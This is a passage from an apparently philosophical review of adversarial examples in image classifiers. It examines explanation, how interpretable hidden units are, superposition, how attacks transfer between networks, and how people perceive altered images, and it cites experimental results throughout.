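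This explanation uses only the functions the networks compute. Wang and colleagues suggest that interacting parts may form a pattern such as an edge, but their measure would be the same if nobody could recognise the pattern. The measure describes a mathematical property that helps predict transfer without any claim about what a network's states represent.

### Explaining a decision and attacking it

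Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a duality between some forms of explanation and adversarial examples in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They define an explanation of an answer as a smallest set of input values that guarantees that answer, whatever the other inputs are. A counterexample is a smallest set of values that guarantees a different answer.

Suppose a classifier answers "panda" when at least two of three pixels are dark. One explanation for that answer is that pixels 1 and 2 are dark, and one counterexample is that pixels 2 and 3 are light. These conflict at pixel 2. In general, every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one input feature. Ignatiev and colleagues showed that one can compute all the counterexamples from all the explanations, and vice versa. Counterexamples close to a given input are its adversarial examples.

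For a fragile network, however, such explanations are too large to read. Suppose the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, gives a score of 0.5. An attacker who can change each input by 0.01 can lower the score by 0.0001 per input. Guaranteeing that the answer stays the same requires holding at least 5,001 inputs fixed, and any 5,001 will do.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to read, because they only describe a change that would have led to a different answer. A bank might tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that finding such an explanation and finding an adversarial example are the same optimisation problem:

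$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \ne f(x),$$

where $d$ measures distance. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods for the two tasks. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

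Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are solutions to the same problem, but the first explain a decision while the second baffle people. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, thought that researchers on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance, which spread tiny changes over many inputs, and that the altered images did not represent possible situations. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They conclude that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people, who understand what a higher income is but see no meaning in a change to the redness of one pixel.

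The philosopher Timo Freiesleben draws a different distinction in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020). An adversarial example must receive a wrong label, while a counterfactual explanation may lead to a right one. A counterfactual explanation should also change the original as little as possible, whereas an attacker can use any change within the limit.

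Freiesleben's account does better with mixed cases. Suppose a bank's program favours people with three credit cards, and an applicant who cannot repay a loan opens a third card to get one. The change is easy to understand, but the approval is still a mistake, so the application is adversarial. Or suppose someone changes a handwritten 3 pixel by pixel until it is an 8, and the network relabels it. The individual pixels have no meaning, but the new label is right, so the image is not adversarial. Meaningful inputs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a changed example to be non-adversarial.

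Browne and Swift are still right that meaning affects whether a person can understand the result. They go further and claim that "there can be no explanation without semantics". Egan could accept this for explanations addressed to a loan applicant, since she thinks a gloss is meant to help an audience understand, but it would not follow that the computation itself requires a gloss.

### A unit that responds to birds, until someone alters the picture

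Browne and Swift suggest making explanations of image classifiers understandable by describing what hidden units respond to. For example, if a unit generally responds to hubcaps, one could say that the network would have labelled a picture "car" had that unit been more active. This requires hidden units to have stable meanings, and adversarial examples severely test whether they do.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made ten altered versions of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, each targeting a different wrong label. They then found the real and altered images that most strongly activated each unit in three networks. One unit near the output of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, seemed to detect bird heads when judged by real photographs alone. Among the altered images, it did not respond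 to actual birds but did respond to various other objects, most of which the network mislabelled as birds.

In general, the more a unit seemed to specialise in some kind of object, the more its response to altered images followed the label the attacker had chosen rather than what was in the picture. A whole layer's activity behaved similarly. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the average altered image was 26% further from real images of its original class than those images were from one another, and 27% closer to real images of the target class than images of its original class normally were.

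A shorter version of the work, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), used photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and other things. In VGG-16, 34.6% of the units matched some object with the real photographs, but only 6.4% did with altered ones. The figures for ResNet-18 were 33.8% and 6.1%, and for AlexNet 17.2% and 10.2%.

The 2017 paper concludes that these units do not truly detect objects or their parts. But a state can represent a bird head and still occur when there is no bird. A frog's visual system may enter its fly-catching state when someone throws a pellet, and philosophers who think this state represents flies say that it misrepresents the pellet as a fly. A defender of Facchin could likewise say that the unit in VGG-16 represented a bird head where there was none, and that this is why the network answered "bird".

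A simpler explanation is that the unit became active because the attack searched for pixels that would raise this network's "bird" output, which the unit helps produce. An attacker who raises that output will therefore tend to activate the unit, whatever anyone thinks it represents. Someone relying on the name "bird head" would have predicted that the unit responds to altered pictures of birds, but it did not. A prediction based on the unit's connections to the output would have been more accurate.

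Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part should become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it should affect the network's ability to use the concept. He finds only weak evidence that single units meet these conditions, though he thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. Duede likewise sees no good reason to think that individual units generally stand for individual things in the world. Neither argument rules out representation by patterns of activity across many units.

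### A traffic light and a bee

Naming features can lead to successful predictions when the features are visible in the picture. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) used an image generator to design visible patches that would fool a ResNet-50. They required each patch to look realistic but unlike the target label. A patch designed to make the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

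Anyone can see the patch in these images, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, but they are far more informative than faint noise. The words "coloured circles" led to a test with an image that no attack on the network had produced. The patches also had some effect when Casper and colleagues printed ten of them and photographed each beside nine objects, with an average confidence of 31% in the target label.

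However, the prediction depended on a description of the image, not on what any hidden state represented. Egan's account allows for the fact that coloured circles raise this network's "fly" score, which concerns its function, and for any tendency of coloured circles to appear in photographs of flies, which concerns the environment.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition offers a reason why single units are so hard to interpret, and also why small perturbations work. A network that has to keep track of thousands of features with only a few hundred units in a layer can give each feature a direction instead of a unit of its own, but the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and a later layer that measures feature $j$ along its direction gets

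$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is usually small because only a few features are present in any one image, but an attacker can increase it by combining features that rarely occur together.

Suppose a network has to store evidence for four animals in two dimensions. It puts "panda" to the east, "gibbon" to the north, "sloth" to the west and "otter" to the south. Opposite directions cancel, so the panda score is the evidence for a panda minus the evidence for a sloth. An image with 0.6 of panda evidence and 0.5 of gibbon evidence gets the label "panda". If an attacker adds 0.2 of sloth evidence, the panda score falls to 0.4 while the gibbon score stays at 0.5, so the label changes to "gibbon" even though the image still contains more evidence for a panda than for any other animal.

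Suppose a second network puts "sloth" opposite "gibbon" and "otter" opposite "panda". The same change lowers its gibbon score to 0.3 and leaves its panda score at 0.6, so the attack does not transfer. On this theory, an attack transfers if both networks arrange their features similarly.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with the artificial inputs mentioned earlier, in which each group of numbers is the evidence for one class. They trained small networks that passed the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. When the groups varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the groups were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.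 When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

These results show one way that data can cause the gradient alignment that makes attacks transfer. As with the altered threes and sevens, accurate networks did not necessarily share weaknesses, since they were more than 95% accurate even when almost no attacks transferred.

Another of their results is less informative than it looks. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best perturbation from the arrangement of the features, and the perturbations that their attacks found had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. But these networks are linear, and the formula for the best perturbation,

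$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

is just the gradient of the difference between two scores. ($W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions used to read off the two classes.) A gradient-based attack on a linear network should follow that direction whether or not there is any superposition.

### Evidence from image classifiers

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output and treated the weights for each label as that label's direction. An attack meant to turn "truck" into "car" also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. On CIFAR-10, the angles between the directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each label.

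The strongest effect therefore comes from an unusual network, whose narrow layer has only two dimensions. It classified 58.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the network with ten. Some correlation is also to be expected in two dimensions, because there are few ways to move from "truck" to "car" in a plane. The effect does not require a narrow layer, however, which is better evidence that the theory applies to ordinary networks. Training often leads a network to use only a few of its dimensions, particularly with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

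Networks that started from different random weights developed similar patterns of interference, which would help attacks transfer between them. But similar angles in the last layer are not enough for transfer, because the earlier layers also have to respond to the altered pixels in similar ways.

Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changed their robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet-18, they could show only that robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a method for controlling superposition in such a network. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues similarly describe it as sufficient but not necessary, and expect it to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

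The theory also differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that robustness depends on the feature and the attacker's budget, so a faint texture is fragile in any network that uses it. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on how a network stores the feature, so the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it perpendicular to the directions that determine the label, and fragile in one that does not.

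### Content or geometry?

Superposition gives a mathematical explanation of the attack in the example with four animals, though it may sound like an explanation by content because its supporters define features as concepts that a network represents. The attack worked because one direction was opposite another, and it would work just as well if the directions had numbers instead of names.

In the artificial task, the geometry almost completely determines the function. The angle between two directions determines how strongly evidence for one class affects the score of another. Rotating all the directions together leaves the angles and the scores unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement compute the same function even if their hidden units have different values. This explains why attacks transfer between them, and it is the sort of explanation that Egan's account calls for. Her ecological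 component would include facts about which kinds of evidence occur together, since these lead to the arrangement.

Facchin's view has more support when it comes to finding features. Nobody knows in advance which directions matter in the middle layers of a network, and researchers often search for them by starting from things they can name. But superposition so far fits Egan's reply to Mace and Roskies that content can guide a search without being part of the finished theory. Once researchers have the directions, the superposition explanation uses only their angles and strengths.

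Stevinson and colleagues mostly avoided the search by working with the last layer, where every direction already has a label. For the middle layers, researchers could use methods that find directions without naming them, then ask people to name as many as they can. If the directions left unnamed predicted transfer as well as the named ones, the names would add nothing to the explanation. If only directions that match human concepts predicted transfer, and no mathematical property distinguished them from the others, Facchin would have the kind of case he needs.

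## How alike the mistakes of different networks are

Facchin's argument relies on the premise that if an image fools one classifier, it is likely to fool another in exactly the same way. How far this is true depends on what counts as "the same way".

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers can count how often the target network gives any wrong label, the same wrong label as the source network, or a label the attacker chose in advance. A chosen label is harder to produce because the attack may fail to produce it even on the source network.

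The strictest measure asks whether the networks agree more than they would without a shared weakness. Two networks may both label an altered panda "gibbon" because both use that label for many damaged pictures, or because this particular panda looks a little like a gibbon to any good classifier. If label $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of one network's errors and $q_c$ of the other's, and the errors are otherwise unrelated, the networks will agree on a fraction

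$$\sum_c p_c\, q_c$$

of the images that both get wrong. This corrects for popular labels, but not for confusions that a particular picture invites.

### Five ImageNet networks in 2016

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared three ResNets of different depths with VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When the researchers altered the photographs to fool one network, without aiming for a particular wrong label, each of the other four mislabelled between 61% and 95% of them. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33%.

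These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 of the 255 brightness steps. Perturbations of one or two steps still fooled the source network every time, but the other networks mislabelled at most 16% of those images.

Agreement on the label was much lower. When two networks both misclassified a photograph altered to fool VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. The highest rate was for two ResNets, and VGG-16 itself agreed with each of the other networks 17% to 23% of the time.

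A few common wrong labels account for a small part of this agreement. VGG-16 answered "jigsaw puzzle" for 15% of the altered photographs and GoogLeNet did so for 7%, so they would both give that answer by chance about 1% of the time. "Prayer rug" and "African chameleon" bring the total to about 2%, and the rarer labels could not raise it above 5%, but the two networks agreed on 16.8% of their shared errors. Some photographs may also be easy to mistake for a particular thing. Ruling out that explanation would require knowing how often the networks agree when noise makes them both mislabel the same photograph.

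Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label rarely transferred to other networks. Liu and colleagues picked a wrong label for each of 100 photographs and altered the photographs to make one network give it. No other network gave the chosen label for more than four of them. They had picked labels far in meaning from the true ones, which probably made the test harder. When they attacked four networks at once, with somewhat larger perturbations, the fifth gave the chosen label for between 11% and 46% of the photographs.

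The researchers also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own labels and unknown training data. Clarifai returned "sea seal" and "ocean" for a photograph of a pug that had been altered so that the networks would classify it as a sea lion. By the researchers' own judgement, 18% of the images made using several networks received a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those made using VGG-16 alone.

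The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes another large comparison in which the attacker's chosen labels did not transfer between architectures. It adds that an attacker can use transfer to identify a hidden network's architecture, which would be impossible if all architectures made the same mistakes.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, examined whether images altered to make one network err cause a second network to give the same wrong label or a different one. In one test they altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a ResNet-18 give chosen labels, then ran the images through a VGG-16. The ResNet-18 misclassified 4,586 of them. Of those, the VGG-16 misclassified 676, and it gave the same wrong label as the ResNet-18 for 426.

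The same result can therefore seem like strong or weak support for Facchin, depending on which images are counted. When both networks were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 63% of the time, far more than the 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong labels. But an image that fooled the ResNet-18 had only a 9% chance of getting the same wrong label from the VGG-16.

Across pairs of networks, the share of images that fooled the target had a correlation above 0.99 with the share that produced the same mistake in both networks. But even very similar networks often made different mistakes. In one test on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights made different mistakes in about 20% of cases. Larger perturbations did not make different mistakes less common.

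On aircraft photographs with 100 labels, the VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 in 6% to 10% of the cases where an attack with a chosen label fooled it, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Attacks without a chosen label produced the same mistake much more often. When the networks disagreed after a single-step attack without a chosen label, they tended to predict different aircraft from the same manufacturer. Some of the agreement may also come from aircraft that look alike, rather than from anything special about the perturbation.

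### One image with two wrong labels

Waseda and colleagues also altered CIFAR-10 images so that two networks would give different wrong labels. This worked for 95% of images with a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. It also worked for 92% with two ResNet-18s that had started from the same weights, so small perturbations don't force even similar networks to make the same mistake.

They explain both kinds of mistake with the useful but non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. An altered image may contain faint patterns of two classes at once, and networks that weigh these patterns differently will give different answers. For example, two classifiers might use the same 1,000 weak measurements, each pointing slightly towards the right label. One gives more weight to the later measurements and the other to the earlier ones, and both are right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker reverses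 the first half of the measurements, the classifier that favours the later ones is still right about 93% of the time, but the other is right only about 7% of the time.

To test the explanation, they trained new networks on the images with two wrong labels. With the labels meant for the ResNet-18, a new ResNet-18 classified 51% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a new VGG-16 classified 54% correctly. With the labels meant for the VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, hardly better than guessing. The images contained useful patterns of both classes, but in this test the ResNet-18 could learn almost nothing from the patterns that had fooled the VGG-16.

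### The attack matters as much as the networks

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much a transfer rate depends on the attack. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network mislabelled when the source was a ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
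|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten basic steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Best gradient-based method | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| Best method using image transformations | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

An image that fools the ResNet-50 will probably fool none of the other networks shown if it was made with the basic attack, but all of them if it was made with the best attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had suggested that methods that fool their source more reliably may transfer less well, and the first two rows fit this. But the last two rows show that an attack can fool its source reliably and also transfer well, so the trade-off can be avoided.

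The stronger methods are evidently better at finding the weaknesses that networks share, so Facchin's word "likely" has no definite meaning unless we specify how the attacker found the image.

An adversarial image made to get a chosen label from one network can now get that label from other networks too, which rarely happened in 2016. With the best method in one group of tests, 80.5% of images received the chosen label from VGG-16, 41.5% from ViT and 93.6% from Visformer, a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. With another method, the rates were 6.2%, 0.9% and 13.6%. Against four of the five defences tested, all but one of the methods in this group produced the chosen label on fewer than 3% of images, and the exception did so on 36% to 49%. Against the fifth defence, the best method produced it on 86.8%.

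Attacks also do not always transfer better between networks of the same type than between convolutional networks and transformers. One attack made for ViT, a transformer, fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 on 87.0% of images but Swin, another transformer, on only 8.4%.

The benchmark's success rates also include images that a target would have mislabelled without an attack. Its adversarially trained target misclassified about 40% of images under even the weakest attacks. Much of this is probably ordinary error, since adversarially trained ImageNet networks often misclassify a third or more of unaltered photographs. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only images that both networks label correctly.

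### Adversarially trained networks share more weaknesses

*Defense That Attacks* compared networks with and without adversarial training, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and changes of up to 16/255. It generated attacks on small networks from four families, one of them transformers, and tested those attacks on eight larger architectures. The table shows the larger networks' average accuracy on the attacked images, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

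| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Comparisons are fairest within a column, where the targets are the same. Attacks made on adversarially trained sources did more damage in both columns, and the difference was larger when the targets were adversarially trained too. The pattern held within and between convolutional networks and transformers. Closely related networks also shared many weaknesses without adversarial training. For example, attacks transferred well from a small DenseNet or vision transformer to a larger one of the same type.

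*Defense That Attacks* proposes that adversarially trained networks rely on more general visual features. Its pixel maps for an ostrich highlight the head, body and legs for an adversarially trained network, and feather texture and background for an ordinary one. A few maps cannot establish that explanation. Adversarial training may simply make networks smoother, and Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when the source classifier was smoother. The attacks were eight times as large as the perturbations used in training, so the results do not show that these networks share weaknesses to the small changes they were trained to resist. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether the networks gave the same wrong labels.

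### Classifiers that look only at edges

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) studied several simple classifiers that do not learn their own visual features. They used a fixed procedure to divide each image into cells and record the directions of the edges in each cell. They trained the classifiers on these records and tested them on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool a VGG16.

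With changes of up to 4/255, a single-step attack reduced the accuracy of the four non-neural classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network, by 14.4%. In all 32 comparisons, the single-step attack reduced the four classifiers' accuracy more than a ten-step attack did, which again suggests that many small steps exploit details specific to the source model.

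The larger drops in accuracy may exaggerate what these classifiers share with the VGG16, because Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on altered versions of their own training images. The classifier with the largest drop correctly classified 60% to 86% of the unaltered training images, but only 33% of new images in an earlier check. The perturbation may therefore have stopped it recognising images it had memorised. A linear classifier gives better evidence, because it scored about 41% on new images and 42% on the training images, and its accuracy still fell to 27% on the altered ones. Random noise also disturbs edges, so a comparison with noise of the same size would show how much of this fall came from the direction of the perturbation.

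### Neural operators with little in common

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, found far less transfer between neural operators that model a heat exchanger for nuclear systems. These networks take 102 numbers describing the inlet flow and the heating along a wall, and predict pressure and velocity throughout the device. Perturbations of a single input made for one design, S-DeepONet, succeeded on it 83% of the time, but on three other designs only 2% to 6% of the time.

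All four designs were about equally accurate on ordinary data, with errors of 1.3% to 1.5%, so learning the same task well did not give them the same weaknesses. Roy and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to each input, $s_i$, and calculated an effective number of sensitive inputs,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

This number is 2 when only two inputs matter and they matter equally. It was about 1 for one design, 4 for S-DeepONet and 32 for the other two. S-DeepONet reads the heating values in sequence and is especially sensitive to the last few.

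This case is only loosely comparable to image classifiers. A neural operator gives no labels, so an attack counted as successful if the error exceeded 30%. The attack also searched, without using gradients, for a large change to one input. In an image, tiny changes to 150,528 pixel values can fool a second network even if it responds in the same direction to only slightly more than half of them. But a change to one input can transfer only if the second network is also sensitive to that input.

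### Which explanations predict the differences

If transfer depends on gradient alignment, it should be a matter of degree and increase with the size of the perturbation. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of different ImageNet networks and called the gradients almost perpendicular. The gradients were still more aligned than chance, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. This weak alignment explains why small perturbations rarely transferred and much larger ones usually did.

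A cosine of 0.02 does not fully explain the transfer, however. The perturbations that transferred were about 18 times as large as ones that fooled the network they were made for, so at that cosine they should have had only a little over a third of the effect of a small direct attack. The rest of the effect may come from directions that the networks share further from the original photograph, or from the general damage that any change of that size does.

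The theory of non-robust features better predicts which label the target will give. It also explains why attacks on several networks at once produce more same-label transfer. When Waseda and colleagues added a DenseNet-121 to the attack on the ResNet-18, the VGG-16 gave the same wrong label as the ResNet-18 in 80% of the cases where both erred, up from 63%, although the attack fooled the ResNet-18 less often. But the theory risks explaining every outcome, since researchers can attribute agreement to shared features and disagreement to different uses of them. To predict the outcome, they have to measure which features each network uses before they try the attack.

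The results weaken Facchin's claim that mathematical contents do not vary with the errors. Waseda and colleagues found that pairs of networks with closer decision boundaries shared more mistakes. This relation is between the functions the networks compute, and it does not show what their hidden states represent. A defender of Facchin could reply that the boundaries are close because the networks represent similar things, but that would need a separate test.

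### A test that could decide

To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers could make two versions of a set of training photographs, with the same faint pattern added to gibbons in one and to sloths in the other. They could train several convolutional networks and several transformers on each version, then alter photographs of pandas to fool one network and test them on all the others. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar when they gave two digits a special pair of pixels, but with only two labels they could not compare which wrong answers the networks gave.

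If regularities in the data determine the shared label, attacks that use the pattern should produce "gibbon" in networks trained on the first version and "sloth" in those trained on the second, whatever their architecture. If the way a network processes images matters more, networks with the same architecture should tend to make the same mistakes, whichever version they were trained on. The researchers should count only pandas that both networks classify correctly before the attack, and compare how often the networks agree under attack with how often they agree under noise strong enough to cause as many errors.

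Researchers could also use the same networks to test content-based explanations. Before the attacks, one group could measure how well the gradients align for each label, while another describes what the hidden units seem to represent. They could then compare which better predicts the shared labels.

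## Whether human perception belongs in the explanation

People learn to recognise animals in the same world that networks' training photographs come from. If an adversarial perturbation contains a real regularity of that world, such as a faint texture that usually comes with gibbons, people might respond to it too. They should not respond to a perturbation that only exploits the way networks process images. Experiments on people can therefore help explain networks' mistakes, and they also test Facchin's claim that adversarial examples do not normally fool people.

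### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with pictures that had fooled a neural network. In most of the experiments, participants guessed which label the network had given each picture. Few of the pictures were altered photographs, and many were abstract patterns that a program had evolved until AlexNet confidently classified them as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel.

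In every experiment, at least 81% of the participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure exaggerates the agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, someone who guesses at random will match AlexNet on one of 48 pictures on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with one match. By this method, 45% of participants would have been counted as agreeing with it even if they had been blindfolded. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average agreement from the same data.

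| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
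| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Solid objects with altered textures, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The agreement between people and the classifier is real but mostly modest. All 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched AlexNet on fewer than half of the 48 pictures.

How often people agree with the network also depends on the alternatives they are given. Dujmović and colleagues asked participants to label ten such patterns, choosing from the network's label and three others, so chance agreement was 25%. When the others were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. The figure fell to 28.5% when the others also suited something visible in the pattern. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and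 the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People seem to have used colours and curves to rule labels out. The network, by contrast, was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

Another of their experiments, which is relevant to transfer, used 20 patterns chosen because at least nine of ten networks gave them the same label. When the alternative labels suited the pattern, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. So networks can share a response that people lack, at least to patterns like these.

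### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone explain their results by distinguishing looking like a thing from looking to be that thing, since a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A network has to output whichever label fits best, so its output cannot show that a pattern only looks like a bagel.

This explains why a network gives some label to a meaningless pattern, but not its confidence in that label, because softmax would let it give each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.1%. It also fits the altered panda badly. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, even when choosing between two labels. Applying their explanation would mean claiming that the picture looks like a gibbon to GoogLeNet, and the only evidence for that is that GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon".

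Facchin counts this as an explanation by cognitive content. But its explanatory part is a fact about the network's output, which has one number for each label and none for mere resemblance. An engineer can state that fact without saying how anything looks to the network.

### Faint signals that people also follow

The experiments closest to the panda example used altered photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a first layer to each of ten networks to imitate how the eye blurs whatever lies away from the centre of gaze, then attacked all ten at once. They allowed changes of up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which people can see. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds before a flickering mask covered it, and then had to say whether it showed, for example, a cat or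 a dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size and general character but no longer lined up with the photograph.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment of the same design in which people's error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. But they note that people may not have seen the wrong animal, because the perturbation may have just covered up useful parts of the right one. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

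Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed experiments in which covering up the animal could not produce the result. In the best of these, they made two copies of one photograph, for instance of an omelette, and altered one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants could look at both for as long as they liked. In some blocks of trials they chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Someone who just picked the more distorted copy would choose the same one in both kinds of block.

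About 390 people took part, and they tended to choose the copy that the attack had pushed towards the animal or object in the question. The effect was small. With changes of two brightness steps, people chose that copy on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%. Larger perturbations had more effect on people, but even with changes of 16 steps, people made few errors when asked directly what a picture showed.

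Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This is some evidence that the perturbations are not merely artefacts of network training, since people share neither the networks' architecture nor their training method. However, people may be responding to a different part of the perturbation than the part that fools the network. They preferred perturbations made with transformers to those made with convolutional networks, and the transformers' perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely. People also tended to choose a perturbation more often when its edges were stronger. Across pictures, the bias in people's choices correlated only weakly with a network's, at 0.13 to 0.29.

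### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used versions of ResNet-50 to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal by an L2 distance of up to 30. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 30 shifts each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising an animal.

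The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among the nine kinds. At the full budget, perturbations from a robust network changed about 90% of their answers. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary ResNet-50 had very little effect, and so did blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen animal.

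Gaziv and colleagues used no data about people to make these pictures. They followed the robust network's gradient, which produced changes that people see as another animal. This resembles transfer between two networks with partly aligned gradients, although people needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did. People changed their answers too, so the pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

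In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues found that robust networks still differ from people in many ways. They searched an image generator for pictures that one robust classifier confidently labelled as one thing, such as "lion", and another labelled as something else, such as "race car". They made 1,008 pictures using four classifiers, and ten people chose between the two labels for each one. Each classifier matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, but the other participants' majority answer predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

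The study's design partly explains the figures near 50%. The two classifiers always gave different labels, so whichever label a person chose, exactly one classifier agreed, and the average over all four had to be about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide better evidence of a gap between classifiers and people. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Even this comparison may overstate the gap a little, because pictures that divide two robust classifiers are probably hard for similar ones. The more robust of the seventeen did not agree with people noticeably more often.

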